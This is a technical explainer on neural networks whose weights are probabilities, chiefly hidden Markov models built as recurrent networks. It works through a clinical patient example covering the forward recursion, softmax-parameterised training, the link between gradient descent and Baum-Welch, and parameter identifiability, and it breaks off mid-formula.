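# Neural networks whose weights are probabilities, and what they offer for transparency

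## What does it mean for a network's weights to be probabilities?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a body of data. Such networks recognise speech, translate text and forecast the course of diseases. Many give their answers as probabilities, but in most networks a single weight has no meaning apart from all the others. In a smaller family of networks, each weight, or each number the network computes directly from its weights, is the probability of a specific event, such as a patient moving from one state of health to another. Researchers build these networks in the hope of keeping the training methods of neural networks while still being able to interpret what the training has produced.

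In an ordinary recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, a weight of 0.1 multiplies the value that one internal unit passes to another. The weight doesn't correspond to anything outside the network. If 0.1 is instead the probability that a stable patient will be declining next month, it means that about ten of every hundred patients who are stable now will be declining a month from now. A doctor can dispute that claim, and follow-up data can show that it is wrong.

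### Ordinary networks and how they learn

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The results are the network's activations. A recurrent network also carries its activations over from one step to the next. Choe, Shin and Spencer (2017), in *Probabilistic Interpretations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the simplest version as two equations:

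hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

outputₜ = g(V hₜ + c)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the list of activations. W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are other adjustable constants, and f and g are nonlinear functions. The network uses the same tables at every step. Each entry in U, such as 0.1, sets how strongly one unit acts on another one step later.

That entry could just as well have been −0.1. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways to change a network's weights without changing anything it computes. One can reorder the units, provided their weights move with them. In a tanh network, one can also pick a unit and reverse the sign of every weight that links it to anything else. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the reversals cancel and the output stays the same for every input. If the network instead uses ReLU, a common function that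 replaces negative numbers with zero, one can multiply all the weights into a unit by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten, which turns the 0.1 into 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical study of when the units of two networks match, points out that a recurrent network reuses its weights, so any such change has to work at every step at once, as a sign reversal does. Networks like these, whose individual weights have no stated meaning, are opaque networks, and so is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

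Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network predicts. For each weight, gradient descent computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure keeps a weight between 0 and 1.

A network that has to output probabilities therefore needs an extra step. Around 1990 the speech researcher John Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, stated the conditions: for any input, the outputs must all be positive and must sum to one. He met them with a function that he named softmax:

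pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The logits are the unconstrained numbers z that go into the softmax. Logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. So do logits of 7.2 and 5, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is another of the symmetries in the survey by Zhao and colleagues. Only the probabilities have a fixed meaning, so a single logit is as uninterpretable as a weight in an opaque network.

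The usual loss for such outputs is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, averaged over the examples. If the network gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9, the loss for that example is 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Bridle imagines choosing every answer at random, according to the network's own outputs. The chance of getting the whole training set right would be the product of the probabilities given to the right answers, and the weights that minimise cross-entropy also maximise this chance. In a sequence model, the right answer at each step is the next observation, and language models learn in the same way.

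### The hidden Markov model

Many networks whose weights are probabilities take them from the hidden Markov model, or HMM. An HMM assumes that a system moves among latent states, which nobody observes, and produces one observation at each step. In *Hidden Markov Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) specify the model by a set of states and three tables of probabilities.

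Suppose that a patient is either stable or declining, and that a monthly test comes back normal or abnormal. The initial probabilities give the chance of each latent state at the start:

| | Stable | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one latent state to another in one step:

| This month | Stable next month | Declining next month |
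|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Declining | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The emission probabilities give the chance of each observation when the system is in a given latent state:

| True state | Normal test | Abnormal test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Declining | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Eight patients in ten arrive stable. A declining patient has a 0.2 chance of being stable again a month later, and the test misses three declining patients in ten. In the transition table, 0.1 is the monthly risk that a stable patient starts to decline, while in the emission table it is the test's false-alarm rate. Baucum, Khojandi and Papamarkou (2020), in *Hidden Markov models as recurrent neural networks*, make the same distinction for clinical use, where transition probabilities describe the course of the disease and emission probabilities describe the accuracy of the tests.

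Every row sums to one, because a stable patient must be in one of the two states next month and every test must have one of the two results. The columns don't have to sum to one, and those of the transition table sum to 1.1 and 0.9. The three tables hold ten numbers, but only five can be chosen freely because each row must sum to one.

The model also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state, and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. So a patient who has been declining for six months has the same 0.2 chance of recovery as one who began to decline last month, and an abnormal result in March affects the chance of another in April only through what it reveals about the patient's state. These are strong assumptions, and what the numbers mean depends on them. If the real chance of recovery falls the longer the decline lasts, 0.2 is at best an average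 over patients with different chances.

### Four places for a probability

Probabilities can occur in a network's outputs, in its activations, in its weights, or in a statistician's beliefs about its weights. The phrase "probabilistic neural network" could refer to any of these cases.

Probabilities most commonly appear in a network as its outputs. Any network that ends in a softmax produces them, whether or not it is opaque. Choe and colleagues, for example, describe the output of a recurrent network as the probability of the next item given all the earlier ones. That output is a valid probability, but none of the network's weights are readable.

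While an HMM runs, its activations are probabilities. They make up its belief state, which is the probability of each latent state given everything observed so far. For the patient, the belief state before the first test is 0.8 and 0.2, from the initial table, and an abnormal result shifts it towards "declining". A rule called the forward recursion updates it. The belief state differs from patient to patient and from month to month, while the tables stay the same for everyone. An opaque network may hold similar information in a scrambled form. Choe and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Jacob Andreas that the hidden units of a recurrent network encode "the whole table of probabilities" that an HMM would compute, rather than any one state.

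The weights that are probabilities are the permanent part of the network, the three tables themselves. Some networks store these probabilities directly. The network that Baucum and colleagues define has as its parameters one list of numbers that sums to one and two tables in which each row sums to one. Other networks store logits, which can take any value, and apply a softmax to each row before using it. Belief Net, which Chen, Chang and Mehta (2025) present in *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, works this way, so a reader looks at the rows after the softmax.

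Bayesian neural networks, a separate subject, represent uncertainty about weights. An ordinary network ends training with one value for each weight. A Bayesian network, as *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains, has a distribution over the weights, which reflects the uncertainty left by limited training data, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. The purpose is to better identify when its predictions are uncertain. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), treat these networks as one of several methods for estimating a model's confidence. A weight in such a network might be "about 0.1, and probably between 0.05 and 0.15", and still be only a multiplier between two units. One can also be uncertain about a transition probability in this way, and then the range is a range of monthly risks. That meaning comes from the HMM, not from the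 Bayesian treatment.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their work from "hidden Markov neural networks", whose name could suggest the same approach. In that design, by Lorenzo Rimella and Nick Whiteley, the weights of an ordinary network are the latent states of an HMM and drift over time as new data arrive.

### What a weight needs in order to be a probability

A number between 0 and 1 has to meet three conditions to be a probability. The designer has to name the random event whose chance it gives, the network has to use it as the chance of that event, and it has to sum to one with the numbers for the alternative events. The transition probability of 0.1 meets all three. It is the chance that a stable patient starts to decline, the model multiplies it by the chance that the patient was stable, and its row sums to one.

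Recent language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek contain numbers that lie between zero and one and sum to one, as probabilities do, but are not the probabilities of any event. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) split the main channel of a transformer into several parallel streams, which a small table of numbers mixes at each layer. When they left these tables unconstrained in a model of 27 billion parameters, the worst-case amplification of a signal through the layers peaked at about 3,000. To keep training stable, they forced every entry to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, so that each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies the method in a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. Any of these tables could serve as the transition table of an HMM, but here an entry of 0.1 means only that a tenth of one stream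 goes into another, and nothing jumps between streams at random.

Attention is a harder case because we can name an event for each weight, but the network does not use the weight as that event's probability. In a translation network, attention assigns each word of the source sentence a positive weight, and the weights sum to one. The event would be that the next translated word comes from that source word. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains that for the weights to be the probabilities of these events, the network would have to make a separate prediction from each source word and then average the predictions using the weights. Standard "soft" attention instead averages the source words' internal representations and makes one prediction from the result.

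The result depends on whether the model predicts or blends first. Suppose two source words each have weight 0.5, and a translation has a logit of 6 from one word and 0 from the other, against a single alternative with a logit of 0. Predicting from each word separately gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.5, which average to 0.75. Blending first gives a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.95. *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction* (2018) makes the same comparison for models that work letter by letter, and finds that the two versions differ only in where the formula places the probabilities.

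In experiments on translation and answering questions about images, Deng and colleagues found that the version with true probabilities predicted better than soft attention, but was slower because it needs a prediction for every source item. They acknowledge that soft attention weights often agree with human judgement about which words correspond. So a number can be informative without being a probability, even though there is no definite statement behind it that could turn out false.

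The relevant kind of transparency is what Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He also warns against trusting it too far. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is readable either way, but a reader who sees only one version may draw the wrong conclusion.

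Transition and emission probabilities have the same weakness, since each is a probability within a model whose states somebody chose. Baucum and colleagues fitted two models to the yearly memory-test scores of 426 people with mild cognitive impairment. Both had three latent states: no impairment, borderline and mild. In a standard HMM, a patient whose true state was borderline had a 0.819 chance of scoring in the borderline range. In a network version that also used age, gender, brain measurements and a second dementia rating, the chance was 0.548, which would mean the test misplaces nearly half of borderline patients. Both figures describe how often the test places borderline patients correctly, so they can contradict each other, as two weights in an opaque network could not. But they conflict only if "borderline" picks out the same people in both models, and nobody can check that because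 latent states can't be observed.

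## How is a hidden Markov model built as a neural network?

An HMM gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The forward recursion, the standard way to compute this probability, is already a recurrent network. At each step, it multiplies a short list of numbers by the transition table and passes the result to the next step. Since about 1990, researchers have built several architectures around this recursion. They differ mainly in how an observation enters the calculation and in the training objective.

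### The forward recursion

Write πⱼ for the probability of starting in state j, aᵢⱼ for the probability of moving from state i to state j, and bⱼ(o) for the probability of observation o in state j. The recursion keeps one number per latent state, αₜ(j), which is the probability that the system produces the first t observations and is in state j at step t:

α₁(j) = πⱼ bⱼ(o₁)

αₜ(j) = (Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ) × bⱼ(oₜ)

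The sum in brackets is a multiplication by the transition table. The factor after it is the emission probability of whatever was observed. For a patient whose first monthly test is normal and whose second is abnormal, the steps are:

| Step | Stable | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability × chance of a normal test | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Multiply by the transition table | 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.66 | 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.12 |
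| Multiply by the chance of an abnormal test | 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066 | 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.084 |

The last two numbers sum to 0.150, which is the probability the model assigns to this pair of results, called the likelihood. Dividing each number by 0.150 gives a belief state of 0.44 for stable and 0.56 for declining, so one abnormal test has made decline slightly more likely than not.

Listing every possible patient history and adding each one's joint probability with the two results gives the same total, 0.150. The probabilities are 0.0648 for stable in both months, 0.0504 for stable then declining, 0.0012 for declining then stable, and 0.0336 for declining in both months. But the number of histories doubles every month and exceeds a billion billion after 60 months. The recursion merges all the histories that end in the same state, so it needs only a few hundred multiplications for 60 months.

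The ordinary recurrent network of the previous section adds the new input to the old activations and passes the sum through a function such as tanh. Here the observation multiplies the activations instead. Bridle still treated the recursion as a recurrent network, though he conceded that such a network was "rather odd, and not very 'neural', but this is engineering, not biology". He designed a recogniser for single spoken words around this network and called it the Alphanet. It contains one HMM for each word in the vocabulary. All the HMMs process the same recording, and the output for a word is the likelihood under its HMM divided by the sum of the likelihoods under all of them. If all the words are equally common, this output is the probability that the speaker said that word.

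The α numbers shrink with every observation, because each is the probability of a longer sequence. Eventually they become too small for the computer to represent and turn into zeros, a problem that lecture slides from the University of Illinois call "massive floating-point underflow". The patient's two results had a geometric mean probability of about 0.39. At that rate, the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks would underflow after roughly a hundred months.

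The remedy is to divide the activations by their sum after every observation and keep the logarithm of the sum. After the first test, the sum is 0.78, the probability of a normal result, and the activations become 0.923 and 0.077. The network continues from these values, and the next sum is 0.192, the probability of an abnormal result given the normal one before it. The likelihood of the two results is 0.78 × 0.192 = 0.150, so adding the logarithms of the sums gives the logarithm of the likelihood. The rescaled activations are also the belief state at each step.

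### Selecting the observation with a ReLU

Baucum and colleagues rebuilt the recursion from standard neural-network layers so that they could later connect it to other networks. Their hidden Markov recurrent network applies the same block of three layers at every step.

The first layer, h₁, has one unit per latent state. At the start it holds the initial probabilities, and afterwards it holds the previous block's output multiplied by the transition table. The second layer, h₂, has one unit for every pair of a state and a possible observation. Its unit for state m and observation l computes

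ReLU(bₘ(l) × h₁(m) + y(l) − 1)

where y(l) is 1 if l is what was observed and 0 if it is not. The third layer, h₃, adds up the units that belong to the same state. In the patient's second month, h₁ holds 0.66 and 0.12, and the result is abnormal:

| Unit in h₂ | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, normal | 0.9 × 0.66 + 0 − 1 = −0.406 | 0 |
| Stable, abnormal | 0.1 × 0.66 + 1 − 1 = 0.066 | 0.066 |
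| Declining, normal | 0.3 × 0.12 + 0 − 1 = −0.964 | 0 |
| Declining, abnormal | 0.7 × 0.12 + 1 − 1 = 0.084 | 0.084 |

The constant −1 makes every unit negative unless the observation cancels the −1, and the ReLU sets the negative units to zero. The network therefore multiplies by the emission probabilities of the observed result using only weighted sums and a ReLU. Training adjusts only the weights in the three tables, and all the other connections are fixed at 1.

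The selection works only if every unit in h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Baucum and colleagues state in a lemma that each unit of h₃ then equals the matching unit of h₁ times the emission probability of the observed symbol. For the observed symbol, the 1 and the −1 cancel, and the ReLU leaves the product unchanged because it isn't negative. For any other symbol, the product is at most 1, so subtracting 1 can't give a positive number, and the ReLU returns 0. If a unit in h₁ could reach 3, the product for an unobserved symbol might exceed 1, and the ReLU would then return a positive number instead of 0.

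They then prove by induction that h₃ equals α at every step:

1. In the first step h₁ holds the initial probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. By the lemma, h₃ holds πⱼ bⱼ(o₁), which is α₁.
2. Suppose that h₃ held αₜ₋₁ one step ago. Then h₁ now holds αₜ₋₁ times the transition table. Each entry is the probability of the earlier observations together with one present state, so it lies between 0 and 1. The lemma applies again, and h₃ holds αₜ.

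The output unit sums the entries of the final h₃ and takes the negative logarithm. Its output is therefore the HMM's negative log-likelihood, which is 1.90 for the patient's two tests, so training the network to minimise this output fits an HMM by maximum likelihood. The output equals the HMM's negative log-likelihood for any valid tables, however they were obtained. This equality no longer holds once a second network feeds in other patient data, because the likelihood is then a different function.

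h₃ is the joint probability of each state and the observations so far, which is why its values, 0.066 and 0.084, don't sum to one. Baucum and colleagues describe it as the probability of each state given those observations, but that is the belief state, which you get by rescaling h₃ to sum to one.

### Training on the next observation

Belief Net, by Chen and colleagues, performs the multiplication directly and takes its output and training loss from language models. For each sequence, it runs the following steps, shown here with the patient's numbers:

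1. Apply a softmax to the initial logits and to each row of the transition and emission logits. This gives the three tables.
2. Set the prior, the probability of each state before any observation, to the initial table: (0.8, 0.2).
3. Read the next observation, here a normal test, and take its column of the emission table: (0.9, 0.3).
4. Multiply the prior by that column, entry by entry: (0.72, 0.06).
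5. Divide by the sum to get the belief state: (0.923, 0.077).
6. Multiply the belief state by the transition table to get the next prior: (0.846, 0.154).
7. Multiply the next prior by the emission table to predict the next observation: normal 0.808, abnormal 0.192.
8. Go back to step 3 until the sequence ends, then return all the predictions.

The loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions, as in a language model. If the patient's second test is abnormal, that result contributes −log 0.192, or 1.65, to the loss. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities predicted for each symbol that occurred, so training the network to predict the next symbol is nearly the same as training it to maximize the likelihood.

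Minimizing Belief Net's loss is not quite the same as maximizing the full likelihood. The model makes its first prediction after the first observation, so the loss doesn't reward it for expecting that observation. For the patient, the full likelihood is 0.150, but the loss uses only the 0.192. Chen and colleagues train on sequences of 256 symbols, where one missing term hardly matters. It would matter more, mostly for the initial table, in the memory-test data of Baucum and colleagues, where each patient has three to five visits.

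The stored weights are slightly redundant. With 64 latent states and 128 possible observations, Belief Net has 12,352 logits, but an HMM of that size has only 12,223 free probabilities. There are 129 extra logits, one for each row in the three tables, because a row's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits.

### A recurrent unit from Bayes' theorem

Belief Net and the hidden Markov recurrent network each represent a single HMM, but in *Bayesian Recurrent Units and the Forward-Backward Algorithm* (Bittar and Garner, 2022), every unit of a layer is its own small HMM. Its two latent states are the presence and absence of some feature of the input. Two of the unit's weights are transition probabilities, the chance that the feature is present if it was present a step ago (τ₁₁) and the chance that it is present if it was absent (τ₀₁).

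Let α be the unit's output at the last step, its probability that the feature was present. The prior for the present step is

p = τ₁₁ α + τ₀₁ (1 − α)

The unit then takes in its new input x. Let r be the probability of x if the feature is absent, divided by its probability if the feature is present. Bayes' theorem gives the new output:

α′ = p / (p + r(1 − p))

For a broad class of distributions, r has the form exp(−Wx − b), where W and b are adjustable. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p then turns the theorem into

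α′ = σ(Wx + b + log(p / (1 − p)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, one of the oldest nonlinear functions in neural networks. So the unit is a weighted sum followed by a standard nonlinearity, like any other, and the sigmoid is there because Bayes' theorem requires it. If the prior never changed, its term would be a constant and the layer would be an ordinary one without memory.

The patient model fits this form if the feature is "declining". Then τ₁₁ is 0.8 and τ₀₁ is 0.1. After a normal first test, α is 0.077, so p is 0.154, as in Belief Net's sixth step. If x is 1 for an abnormal test and 0 for a normal one, the emission table gives W = 3.04 and b = −1.10. The abnormal test contributes 1.95 to the sum and the prior contributes −1.70. The new belief is σ(0.24) = 0.56, the same as before.

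In this example, W has a definite meaning even though it is not a probability. An abnormal result adds W + b = 1.95 to the log-odds of decline, which multiplies the odds by seven, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.1 in the emission table.

Bittar and Garner also derive a backward pass that revises the probabilities of earlier states using later observations. After the abnormal second test, the probability that the patient was already declining in the first month rises from 0.077 to 0.232. Recurrent networks usually take later inputs into account by adding a second set of units that processes the sequence in reverse, which doubles the input weights. The Bayesian version reuses the transition probabilities and needs no new weights. Bittar and Garner derive it first from the HMM literature and then from the Kalman smoother, a related method for continuous quantities, and prove that both derivations give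 the same answer.

This requires assuming that the features evolve independently of each other. For this reason, Bittar and Garner expected the units to work best near the end of a speech recogniser, after other layers had separated the signal into less entangled features. There, the transition probabilities are harder to interpret than those in the patient example, because training determines which feature each of the layer's 512 units represents. A persistence of 0.8 is still a probability within the unit's model, but the feature it describes has not been identified.

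### How softmax keeps the rows valid

Gradient descent applied directly to the probabilities of an HMM would immediately break the rule that each row must sum to one. For example, the row for stable patients is 0.9 for staying stable and 0.1 for starting to decline. Every possible history of the patient's illness includes exactly one move between the two months, and the history's probability is proportional to the entry for that move, so raising any entry raises the computed likelihood. The slopes of the log-likelihood are 0.48 for staying stable and 3.36 for starting to decline. A gradient step of size 0.1 would change the row to 0.948 and 0.436, which sum to 1.38. Further steps would keep increasing the sum, and the computed likelihood would soon no longer be the probability of anything.

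Storing logits avoids this, because the softmax turns any values into a valid row. Raising one probability then lowers the others. The idea is old. Baldi, Hunkapiller and colleagues, in *Hidden Markov Models in Molecular Biology*, proposed a smooth alternative to Baum-Welch that could update the model after each sequence. *Smooth on-line learning algorithms for hidden Markov models* (1994) gave a family of such methods that store the parameters in softmax form, and proved that they follow the gradient exactly or approximately. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, uses the same softmax form for a close relative of the HMM, in which each input symbol selects its own transition table. He lays out the steps as successive layers that share their weights. This model has no emission step, so its activations always sum to one and need no rescaling.

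A softmax can't produce an exact zero from finite logits, so if a transition is impossible, such as from dead to alive, the designer has to remove it from the table by hand.

### What the gradient measures

The gradient for a transition logit has a simple form, which comes from asking how often the model thinks each transition happened. Dividing the probabilities of the four histories by their total of 0.150 gives the chance of each history, given the two test results:

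| First month → second month | Probability given both tests |
|---|---|
| Stable → stable | 0.432 |
| Stable → declining | 0.336 |
| Declining → stable | 0.008 |
| Declining → declining | 0.224 |

Because there is only one move, these probabilities are also the expected counts of the four transitions. For longer sequences, the expected count cᵢⱼ is the probability of a move from i to j, summed over every step. The expected count of all moves from state i, including those back to i, is written cᵢ. For "stable" it is 0.432 + 0.336 = 0.768.

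The derivation has three steps. Let L be the likelihood and zᵢⱼ the logit behind aᵢⱼ.

First, the slope of log L with respect to log aᵢⱼ is cᵢⱼ. If aᵢⱼ grows by one percent, a history that contains the move from i to j twice becomes about two percent more probable, and a history without the move is unchanged. Averaged over histories, L grows by about cᵢⱼ percent. Eisner (2016) shows in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop* that this holds for a large class of models, including grammars. *End-to-End Training of a Neural HMM with Label and Transition Probabilities* (2023) derives the same count for speech recognition.

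Second, the softmax makes each probability in a row depend on every logit in that row. A small increase in zᵢⱼ raises log aᵢⱼ by (1 − aᵢⱼ) times the increase and lowers the logarithm of every other entry in the row by aᵢⱼ times the increase.

Third, combining the two gives

∂ log L / ∂zᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ (1 − aᵢⱼ) − aᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cᵢⱼ) = cᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ cᵢ

The gradient for a transition's logit is the expected count of that transition, minus its probability times the expected count of all transitions from the same state. For a stable patient starting to decline, it is 0.336 − 0.1 × 0.768 = 0.259. Training raises this logit because the expected count given the tests, 0.336, is higher than the 0.077 predicted from the table. The gradient for staying stable is −0.259, because the gradients in a row always sum to zero. *Feedback-augmented Non-homogeneous Hidden Markov Models for Longitudinal Causal Inference* (2025)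 has the same difference of counts in a model whose transition probabilities change with a person's circumstances.

The Alphanet's gradients contain these counts too, but with weights that depend on how well it recognised the word. If it gave the right word a probability of 0.7, the counts from that word's HMM have a weight of 0.3. The counts from each wrong word's HMM have a weight of minus the probability it gave that word, so training makes the recording less likely under those models.

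Nobody has to program the counting, because backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, does it. It starts at the output and works back through every multiplication and addition. Applied to the forward recursion, it first finds how much the likelihood depends on each α. For the first month, this is 0.16 for stable and 0.58 for declining, which are the probabilities of an abnormal second test from each starting state. The Baum-Welch algorithm computes the same numbers in its backward pass. Bridle had noticed the resemblance in the Alphanet, and Eisner shows that differentiating the forward pass produces the backward pass. He writes that computational linguists had been backpropagating for years "without realizing it".

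### Baum-Welch and gradient descent

Baum-Welch uses the expected counts more directly. In each round, as *A linear memory algorithm for Baum-Welch training* describes it, the procedure computes how often it expects each transition and emission to occur under the present tables, and sets the new probabilities from those counts:

new aᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / cᵢ

Baum-Welch stops changing a transition probability aᵢⱼ when the new value equals the old one, which means cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ cᵢ. The gradient cᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ cᵢ is zero under the same condition. The same argument works for the initial and emission tables, with counts of starting states and of observations in each state. The two methods therefore have the same possible stopping points, provided the data give every state some chance of being visited. Otherwise, the Baum-Welch formula divides zero by zero. *Multi Layer Analysis* (2011) likewise states that a model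 Baum-Welch leaves unchanged is a critical point of the likelihood. Such a point may still be a poor solution, and the two methods can end at different points from the same start.

Belief Net, as Chen and colleagues trained it, satisfies the condition only approximately. The missing first observation doesn't affect the transition gradients, because its probability doesn't depend on the transition table, but it changes the gradients for the other two tables. Their optimiser, AdamW, also applies weight decay, which pulls every logit slightly towards zero at each step and so every row towards equal probabilities.

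Baum-Welch and gradient training differ more in the steps they take than in where they end up. After seeing the one patient, Baum-Welch changes the monthly risk of decline from 0.1 to 0.336 / 0.768 = 0.4375 in a single round. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 on the logits changes it to 0.105. The Baum-Welch change of 0.3375 equals the logit gradient, 0.259, divided by the expected count of leaving the state, 0.768. Salakhutdinov, Roweis and Ghahramani prove a general version in *Relationship between gradient and EM steps in latent variable models*. They show that each Baum-Welch step is the gradient multiplied by a matrix, and that the result still points in a direction that increases the likelihood.

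Baum-Welch never lowers the likelihood and needs no step size. Gradient descent has neither advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and too large a step can make the model worse. But small steps suit small samples, because a gradient step from ten sequences changes the model only slightly, whereas a full Baum-Welch update from the same ten would discard what the model had learned from earlier sequences. Gradient descent also works when no formula gives the best new parameter values from the counts. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (2014) explains that one can then hold the counts fixed and optimise against them, or recompute them every time the parameters change, which can take a lot of computation.

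Which method needs fewer rounds depends on how clearly the observations reveal the latent states. Baum-Welch is the HMM case of a general procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM). *Optimization with EM and Expectation-Conjugate-Gradient* (2003), by the same three researchers, shows that EM converges fast when little information is missing and very slowly when most of it is. They generated sequences from HMMs with five states and five symbols. When the sequences were highly structured, EM converged within 10 to 15 rounds and beat a gradient method. When every state emitted the five symbols with nearly equal probability, so that an observation gave little information about the state, the gradient method did better. They suggested a hybrid that switches to the gradient method when the belief states become too uncertain.

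A single pass over one sequence takes about the same amount of computation with gradient training as with Baum-Welch, whose counting step does essentially the same work as computing the gradient. For d latent states and T steps, the forward recursion takes on the order of Td² operations. Eisner points out that computing the gradient multiplies this number by only a small constant, although the computer has to keep the intermediate results in memory.

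The saving in Belief Net comes from how many sequences it processes before each update. Baum-Welch, in its usual form, goes through all N sequences. Belief Net takes a random batch of B. Chen and colleagues put the costs per update at

Baum-Welch: on the order of N × T × d²

Belief Net: on the order of B × T × (d² + dm)

where m is the number of possible observations. The extra term dm is the price of predicting a probability for every possible next observation instead of only the one that occurred. In one of their experiments N was 4,000, B was 10, d was 64 and m was 128. By these formulas an update of Belief Net was about 130 times cheaper, even though it did three times as much work per sequence.

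Each Belief Net update also achieves less than a Baum-Welch round, so Belief Net needs many more updates. In that experiment, it made 2,000 updates in 20 minutes on a laptop, while Baum-Welch took 51 minutes for 20 rounds. Counting repeats, Belief Net processed 20,000 sequences and Baum-Welch processed 80,000. Chen and colleagues set the number of updates and rounds in advance, so the times partly reflect those limits.

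## Can training recover the true probabilities?

Baum-Welch and gradient descent both produce valid tables, but the probabilities in them can still be wrong. Suppose the patient model generated a set of test results, and a researcher who sees only those results fits a two-state HMM to them. The fitted monthly risk of decline will be close to the true 0.1 only if the results contain enough information to determine it and training finds the right tables.

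### Names for the states

If the two states of the patient model are swapped, the first one starts with probability 0.2, persists with probability 0.8 and gives a normal test with probability 0.3. Every sequence of test results keeps the same probability, so no amount of data can show which state should be called "stable". A model with r states has r! equivalent versions, one for each ordering of the states, which is 6 for three states and about 10⁸⁹ for the 64 states of Belief Net.

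Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this label swapping. It doesn't harm maximum likelihood, because all the versions describe the same states in a different order. But it can cause serious problems for Bayesian methods, which average over many possible tables and may mix one state's numbers with another's.

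The names therefore come from people who read the emission table after training, or from the starting values. A state that starts with a 95% chance of an abnormal test will usually still be the state with more abnormal tests after training. The states need to differ at the start. If every row begins with equal probabilities, the states are interchangeable and receive the same expected counts, so neither Baum-Welch nor gradient descent ever separates them.

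### Tables that fit equally well

For some HMMs, the data leave more than the names of the states undecided. Suppose that both rows of the transition table are (0.5, 0.5) and that patients start in either state with equal probability. Each month, the two states are then equally likely, regardless of earlier months. If a normal test has a chance of 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, each result is normal with probability 0.5, whatever the earlier results were. Chances of 0.6 and 0.4 predict the same data. Even with unlimited results, a researcher could not tell a test that identifies the state 90% of the time from one that does little better than guessing.

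What usually makes the tables recoverable is that the state persists from month to month. Take a two-state model that has run long enough for the proportion of patients in each state to settle. Let p be the chance of moving from the first state to the second, q the chance of moving back, and d the difference between the two states' chances of a normal test. The covariance of two results k months apart, which measures how strongly they depend on each other, is

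covariance = pq / (p + q)² × d² × (1 − p − q)ᵏ

For the patient model, the covariance is 0.056 after one month and 0.039 after two. The second is 0.7 times the first, so p + q is 0.3, however accurate the test is. The overall rate of normal results and the frequencies of runs of three results determine the remaining probabilities. In the coin-toss model, p + q is 1, so every covariance is zero. That leaves only the overall rate, which is not enough to determine two emission probabilities.

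Allman and colleagues prove that such failures are exceptional. Let r be the number of latent states and κ the number of possible observations. Their theorem states that the tables of an HMM are generically identifiable, up to renaming, from the probabilities of all runs of 2k + 1 consecutive observations if

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three consecutive observations are enough for two states and two possible results, and five are enough for 64 states and 32 symbols. "Generically" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible tables, just as a line takes up no area on a page. Tables drawn at random would avoid them with probability one. Ted Petrie had proved a similar result in 1969, and his conditions exclude any transition table in which one row is a weighted combination of the others, as when both rows are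 (0.5, 0.5).

The theorem assumes that the system starts in its long-run proportions, but in the patient model 80% of patients arrive stable and only two-thirds are stable in the long run. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the number of latent states and the exact probabilities of the runs, which would take unlimited data to learn. If the researcher allows three states when there are two, the model can split "declining" into two identical copies and divide the monthly risk of 0.1 between them, as 0.05 and 0.05 or as 0.01 and 0.09. Every division gives the same predictions, so only the sum is meaningful.

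With a limited amount of data, tables that are merely close to an exception are hard to recover too. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, measure how hard for models with two states. Trouble arises when the system almost never leaves one of the states, when the next state hardly depends on the present one, or when the two emission rows are nearly equal. In the worst case, the number of observations needed to estimate the emission probabilities to a given accuracy grows in proportion to

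1 / (δ² ε⁴ ζ⁴)

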